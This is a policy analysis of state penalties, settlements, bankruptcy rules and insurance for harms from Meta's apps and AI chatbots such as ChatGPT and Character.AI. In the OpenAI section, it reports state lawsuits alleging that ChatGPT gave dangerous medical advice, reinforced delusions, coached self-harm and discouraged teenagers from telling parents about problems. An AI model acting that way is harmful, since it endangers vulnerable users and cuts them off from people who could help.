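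Meta is expected to appeal. It argues that the penalty is unconstitutionally excessive, and that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the statements or suffered from them. Its lawyers also say the law does not protect people who were not using Facebook, an argument that could cut the penalty by billions. Apps tied to misuse touched the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans. If a higher court counted only those people, at $570 per violation, the penalty would fall to about $13 billion.

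Appeals usually help a company by delaying payment, but interest on this judgment is 15% a year, or about $10.3 million a day. A three-year appeal that failed would add more than $11 billion. Meta can borrow for much less than 15%, so appealing makes sense only if it thinks it has a good chance of winning.

New Mexico's lawyers had argued that Meta would change only if the sum affected its share price. The shares were trading 2% higher after the announcement, perhaps because investors had feared a larger award, as with Facebook's 2019 penalty, or because they expect a higher court to reduce this one.

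Forty-eight states and territories settled their own claims over Cambridge Analytica for $459 million in total, less than 2% of what New Mexico won alone. They will be paid years before New Mexico, which could still lose most of its award.

### The other states' settlement

Meta settled the child safety claims of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories on 26 August 2026. The settlement came in the second week of a trial in which California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. The reported total of $18 billion includes a separate deal of more than $1 billion with Texas (JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026)). PPC Land used the main agreement's exhibits to add up its four parts.

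| Payment | Total | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed instalments | $11.66 billion | Ten equal payments, the first due by 26 September 2026 and the rest every January from 2027 |
| Contingent instalments | $5.02 billion | Only if rivals accept similar terms |
| Cambridge Analytica claims | $459 million | Fixed |
| States' legal costs | $75 million | Due within 30 days |

The guaranteed instalments are fixed in dollars, so inflation will erode their value. Discounted at 5%, they were worth about $9.7 billion when Meta signed. Adding the two small payments brings the total close to the $10 billion legal expense that Meta expected to record, which is about two months of its 2025 profit.

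The agreement lists uses for the money but does not require them, and no fixed share has to go to mental health. States can expand the 988 crisis line and text lines for young people, run after-school programmes, pay for youth mental health services, hire digital literacy counsellors or give grants to school districts. Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) says the state will spend its $366 million or more on crisis services, digital wellness and similar work, but a portion will go to the general fund. California's share is set aside to address harm to young people, and its attorney general can use $50 million from each of the first two payments for grants and consumer relief.

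Neither PPC Land's account of the agreement nor the announcements from California and Massachusetts mentions a rule against using settlement money to replace existing funding. New York will receive at least $78.9 million a year, enough to replace all the money its 2025 budget gave the 988 crisis line while still spending the settlement on a listed purpose.

The $5 billion in contingent payments gives the states a financial interest in regulating Meta's competitors. A state receives the money only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all adopt similar limits on teenagers' use, through a settlement, a law or a certified voluntary change. Any of the three with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe at least as much as Meta's contingent payments, either to that state or across a group of states. If the conditions are not met within ten years, Meta keeps the money. Tobacco companies used a similar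 arrangement in 1998, making the states responsible for limiting competition from companies outside the deal.

Here the pressure may benefit children as well as Meta, since a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can otherwise move to TikTok. But the agreement does not count AI chatbots as new competitors, so the states could collect the $5 billion even if teenagers moved to a companion chatbot whose provider had not accepted any limits.

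Meta must also change its products, and some of the changes could cost it more than the instalments. Teenagers get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram by default, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees. Meta must silence most notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes, and disable filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. The time limits last five years. If the rivals join, the daily limit falls to one hour on each app and lasts for the full ten-year term.

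The limits have gaps, since messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the two hours. They also depend on knowing who is a teenager. Within a year, Meta must have a system for checking age. A commercial method may mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17. Methods that Meta builds itself are allowed more mistakes at first. An independent auditor will check the results and report to the states. None of the statutory penalties for chatbots would produce such detailed rules by itself.

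| | Tobacco, 1998 | Opioid distributors, 2021 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date | 18 years | 10 years |
| What changes the total | Cigarette sales and inflation | How many local governments sign | Whether rivals accept similar terms |
| How states can spend it | On anything | At least 85% on remediation | A list of suggested uses |
| Main limits on conduct | Marketing | Suspicious drug orders | Teenagers' use of the apps |

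The Meta settlement's terms on spending are closer to those of the tobacco deal than to those of the opioid deals, although the problems with tobacco money were well known by 2026. It improves on the tobacco deal in one respect, because its fixed payments give the states no financial stake in the behaviour they sued over.

### The states' cases against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents or the authorities about personal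 problems.

These eight cases rely on consumer protection law, like New Mexico's cases against Meta. This lets a state sue without waiting for a chatbot law to take effect, and over earlier conduct that such a law usually wouldn't cover. However, the case may depend on what OpenAI told the public, not on what ChatGPT told a child. A provider that promised little about safety would be harder to sue for deception, but it could still break a law such as New York's Article 47 by having no suicide protocol.

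The states want financial penalties and changes to how ChatGPT works. They have also asked the courts to stop OpenAI from developing AI models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. That request goes far beyond anything in the Meta settlement, and a judge may doubt that a law on deceptive trade practices allows it. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders. It will probably also argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's outputs, and that the people who were harmed were already in crisis.

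The possible penalties depend on how each state counts violations. Iowa allows up to $40,000 per violation, eight times New Mexico's figure. But under Iowa's consumer fraud law, repeating the same conduct to more than one person does not make each repetition a separate violation. One false claim about safety that reached all 3.2 million Iowans might therefore cost at most $40,000. If violations were counted by resident, as in New Mexico, the maximum would be $128 billion.

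Where the money goes would also depend on the state. Nebraska's constitution, like New Mexico's, gives penalties to schools. Arizona puts them into a fund for the attorney general's work on consumer fraud, and Idaho and Montana also use them to pay for enforcement. Kansas and Florida put civil penalties under their consumer laws into the general fund. None of these rules sends money to a crisis line or to the users who were harmed, so paying either would require restitution or a settlement that directs the money there.

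The cases could end in a joint settlement, as the ones against Meta did. Forty-two states, led by New York, are investigating OpenAI. If they negotiate together, they could add protections that the Meta agreement lacks, such as a fixed share for crisis care and a yearly report on what each state would have spent without the settlement.

### Settlements with families

Families usually settle privately, so the public rarely learns how much the company paid over a death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits, including one by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. They did not publish the terms. Dozens of private lawsuits against OpenAI are still pending.

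Keeping a settlement secret can protect a grieving family, and a company may pay more for secrecy. But secrecy weakens the deterrent effect on other companies. A chatbot provider that never hears the result of a lawsuit cannot use it to adjust its estimate of what a lawsuit would cost, as paper mills could when a neighbour was fined. A court could publish the total without naming the family, or a law could require providers to report settlements to the attorney general, who would publish yearly figures.

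### When the provider cannot pay

All these sums assume that the company has the money. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed what happens when it does not. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the expected penalty is not *p × F* but

*p × min(F, A)*

where *A* is the value of the company's assets. Once *F* is larger than *A*, raising the penalty has no further effect.

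Suppose a provider's chatbot has a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm, and safeguards that cost $4 million a year would remove the risk. A provider that could pay for all the harm would face an expected cost of $10 million a year and would buy the safeguards. A provider with only $30 million in assets would face an expected cost of $600,000 a year, so it would save money by taking the risk, even if the penalty were $5 billion.

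Shavell showed that such a company also has little reason to buy liability insurance. Full cover in this example would cost at least $10 million a year, mostly to pay for harm the provider could otherwise leave its victims to bear. The problem is therefore worst for young companies with many users and few assets, which are common in AI. Unlike a large company under a flat cap, they may have too little to lose however large their legal liability is.

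Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof by paying out their money before the claims arrive, as Purdue did when it paid billions of dollars to the Sackler family.

### Who gets paid first in bankruptcy

When a company goes bankrupt, federal law decides the order in which creditors share what is left. In a liquidation, where a trustee sells everything, the order is roughly:

1. lenders with a claim on particular property, such as a mortgage
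2. the costs of the bankruptcy, employees' recent wages and some taxes
3. ordinary creditors, including suppliers and people the company injured
4. fines, penalties and punitive damages
5. the owners, after interest on all the earlier claims

Section 726(a)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code gives penalties this low rank to the extent that they are "not compensation for actual pecuniary loss". A group of creditors normally receives nothing until the groups above it have been paid in full.

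Suppose a bankrupt chatbot provider sells its assets for $32 million. Lawyers, wages and taxes take $10 million, which leaves $22 million. Families have valid claims for $60 million in damages, suppliers are owed $28 million, and a state has won a $50 million penalty. The table compares the actual rule with one that treats the penalty like any other debt.

| Creditor | Owed | Receives under the actual rule | Receives if penalties ranked equally |
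|---|---|---|---|
| Families | $60 million | $15 million | $9.6 million |
| Suppliers | $28 million | $7 million | $4.5 million |
| State | $50 million | Nothing | $8 million |

The ranking protects victims. Once a company is insolvent, its owners will get nothing anyway, so a penalty no longer takes money from them. If the state collected $8 million, most of it would come from the families. Giving that money to a suicide prevention fund would not make this much fairer to parents who had lost a child.

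Ranking penalties higher could make lenders more careful, because a bank that knew a state could collect ahead of it would want to see a chatbot's safety tests before lending to the provider. To get this effect without hurting families, Congress would have to put victims first, penalties second and commercial lenders last. States could not make this change themselves, because state law cannot alter the order of payment in a federal bankruptcy.

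Earmarking a penalty doesn't improve its rank in bankruptcy, because rank depends on whether the payment compensates the creditor for a loss, not on how the creditor will spend it. A state that had paid $5 million for emergency counselling because of a chatbot might be able to claim that cost as an ordinary creditor, and in the example it would receive about $1.2 million. Labelling a payment as compensation, which lets a solvent company deduct it from its taxes, can therefore help the state when the company is insolvent.

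### Character.AI

Character.AI lets users talk to AI versions of celebrities, cartoon characters and invented people, including some that present themselves as therapists. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and in early December a buyer won the auction for its platform with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

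The states' most visible intervention so far has been an objection by 42 attorneys general to the sale of users' chats. According to the Tennessee Attorney General, a court filing listed private conversations, disclosures about mental health and payment details among the information the company holds. When it announced the auction result, the company said that user data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. This exclusion protects children's privacy, but the children's conversations may also be the best evidence their families have. If the company deletes these conversations before the court has dealt with every claim, some families may be unable to prove theirs.

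Bankruptcy stops most private lawsuits against the company, so families who have not settled must usually file a claim in the bankruptcy court. States can continue cases to enforce their laws, but they cannot collect a penalty outside the bankruptcy. Kentucky, for instance, sued Character.AI in January 2026 under the state's consumer protection law, which allows penalties of up to $2,000 per violation. If a court counted 100,000 violations, the maximum would be $200 million, six times the winning bid, but Kentucky would probably still receive nothing in a liquidation.

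New York's suicide prevention fund would do no better. Article 47 had been in force for 341 days when Character.AI announced its bankruptcy. Even if the company had violated it every day, the maximum penalty would have been about $5.1 million, and that penalty would have ranked behind the claims of every family and supplier. But courts often treat penalties for violations after the filing as a cost of running the business, which is paid early. A company that keeps its chatbot running during bankruptcy therefore still has a reason to obey the law.

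If the company reorganises or sells its business under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code instead of liquidating, creditors can agree to a different division, but any creditor who votes against the plan must receive at least as much as in a liquidation. A state could expect nothing in a liquidation, so it has little power to bargain for money. It may have more influence over the sale itself, as the objections about user data suggest.

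The buyer will normally get the platform free of the old company's debts. This raises the price, which helps the families, but it also lets the service continue while the claims over its earlier conduct stay with a company that has only the money from the sale. From January 2027, New York's Article 48 will allow orders to destroy an algorithm. In a case like this, such an order would take a dangerous product off the market but could also destroy the asset that was going to pay its victims.

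In August 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders, and much of that money left the company to buy out investors. A bankrupt company can sometimes recover such payments for its creditors, but federal law normally covers only those made within two years before the filing, and most state laws cover four. The creditors would generally have to show that the company was insolvent at the time or left itself with too little money to operate. That would be difficult because Character.AI kept operating for another two years. The families who settled in January 2026 were better placed because they had also sued Google.

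### Making sure that someone can pay

New York's Article 48 makes affiliated companies jointly liable, which matters most when a wealthy group owns a subsidiary with few assets. Suppose a group with $50 billion in revenue puts its companion chatbot in a subsidiary with $2 million in assets, and the subsidiary owes the state $7.5 million for exposing 300 minors to unsafe features. Under ordinary company law, the state could usually collect no more than the $2 million, but with joint liability it could collect the whole penalty from the parent company.

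But the rule covers only deliberate avoidance, and a company can often give another reason for its structure, such as tax or a joint venture. The rule also wouldn't normally reach an outside company that had licensed the technology or investors who had already sold their shares, and it doesn't help against an independent start-up with no rich parent company. It would be most useful against manoeuvres like Johnson & Johnson's. Between 2021 and 2025, the company tried three times to move lawsuits over its talcum powder into the bankruptcy of a subsidiary it had created, and courts rejected each attempt.

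Legislators could also require providers to hold enough assets, or post a bond, to cover the harm they might cause. American law already requires the operators of many ships to prove they could pay for an oil spill. If a chatbot did an average of $20 of harm per young user, a provider with 100,000 young users would have to set aside $2 million. The figure is difficult to choose, because a requirement large enough for the worst case would keep most start-ups out of the market, including careful ones.

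Compulsory insurance costs a start-up less than setting aside the whole sum, because the start-up pays only a yearly premium. For the example provider with $30 million in assets, full cover would cost about $10 million a year without safeguards and very little with them. The provider would therefore spend $4 million on the safeguards, as a company that could pay for all the harm would.

This works only if insurers can tell safe chatbots from dangerous ones. If an insurer charged every provider the same premium, safeguards would not lower a provider's premium, and the provider would have less reason to be careful because the insurer would pay its victims. Insurers have little experience of pricing harm from chatbots, and in late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A state could help by requiring providers to report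 suicide-related incidents and by publishing test results for each product.

Insurance would do more for families than for a penalty fund, because many states bar insurers from paying a company's civil penalties. In the bankruptcy example, a policy that paid the families' $60 million in full would leave the $22 million for the suppliers, who would get 79 cents on the dollar instead of 25. The state would still get nothing.
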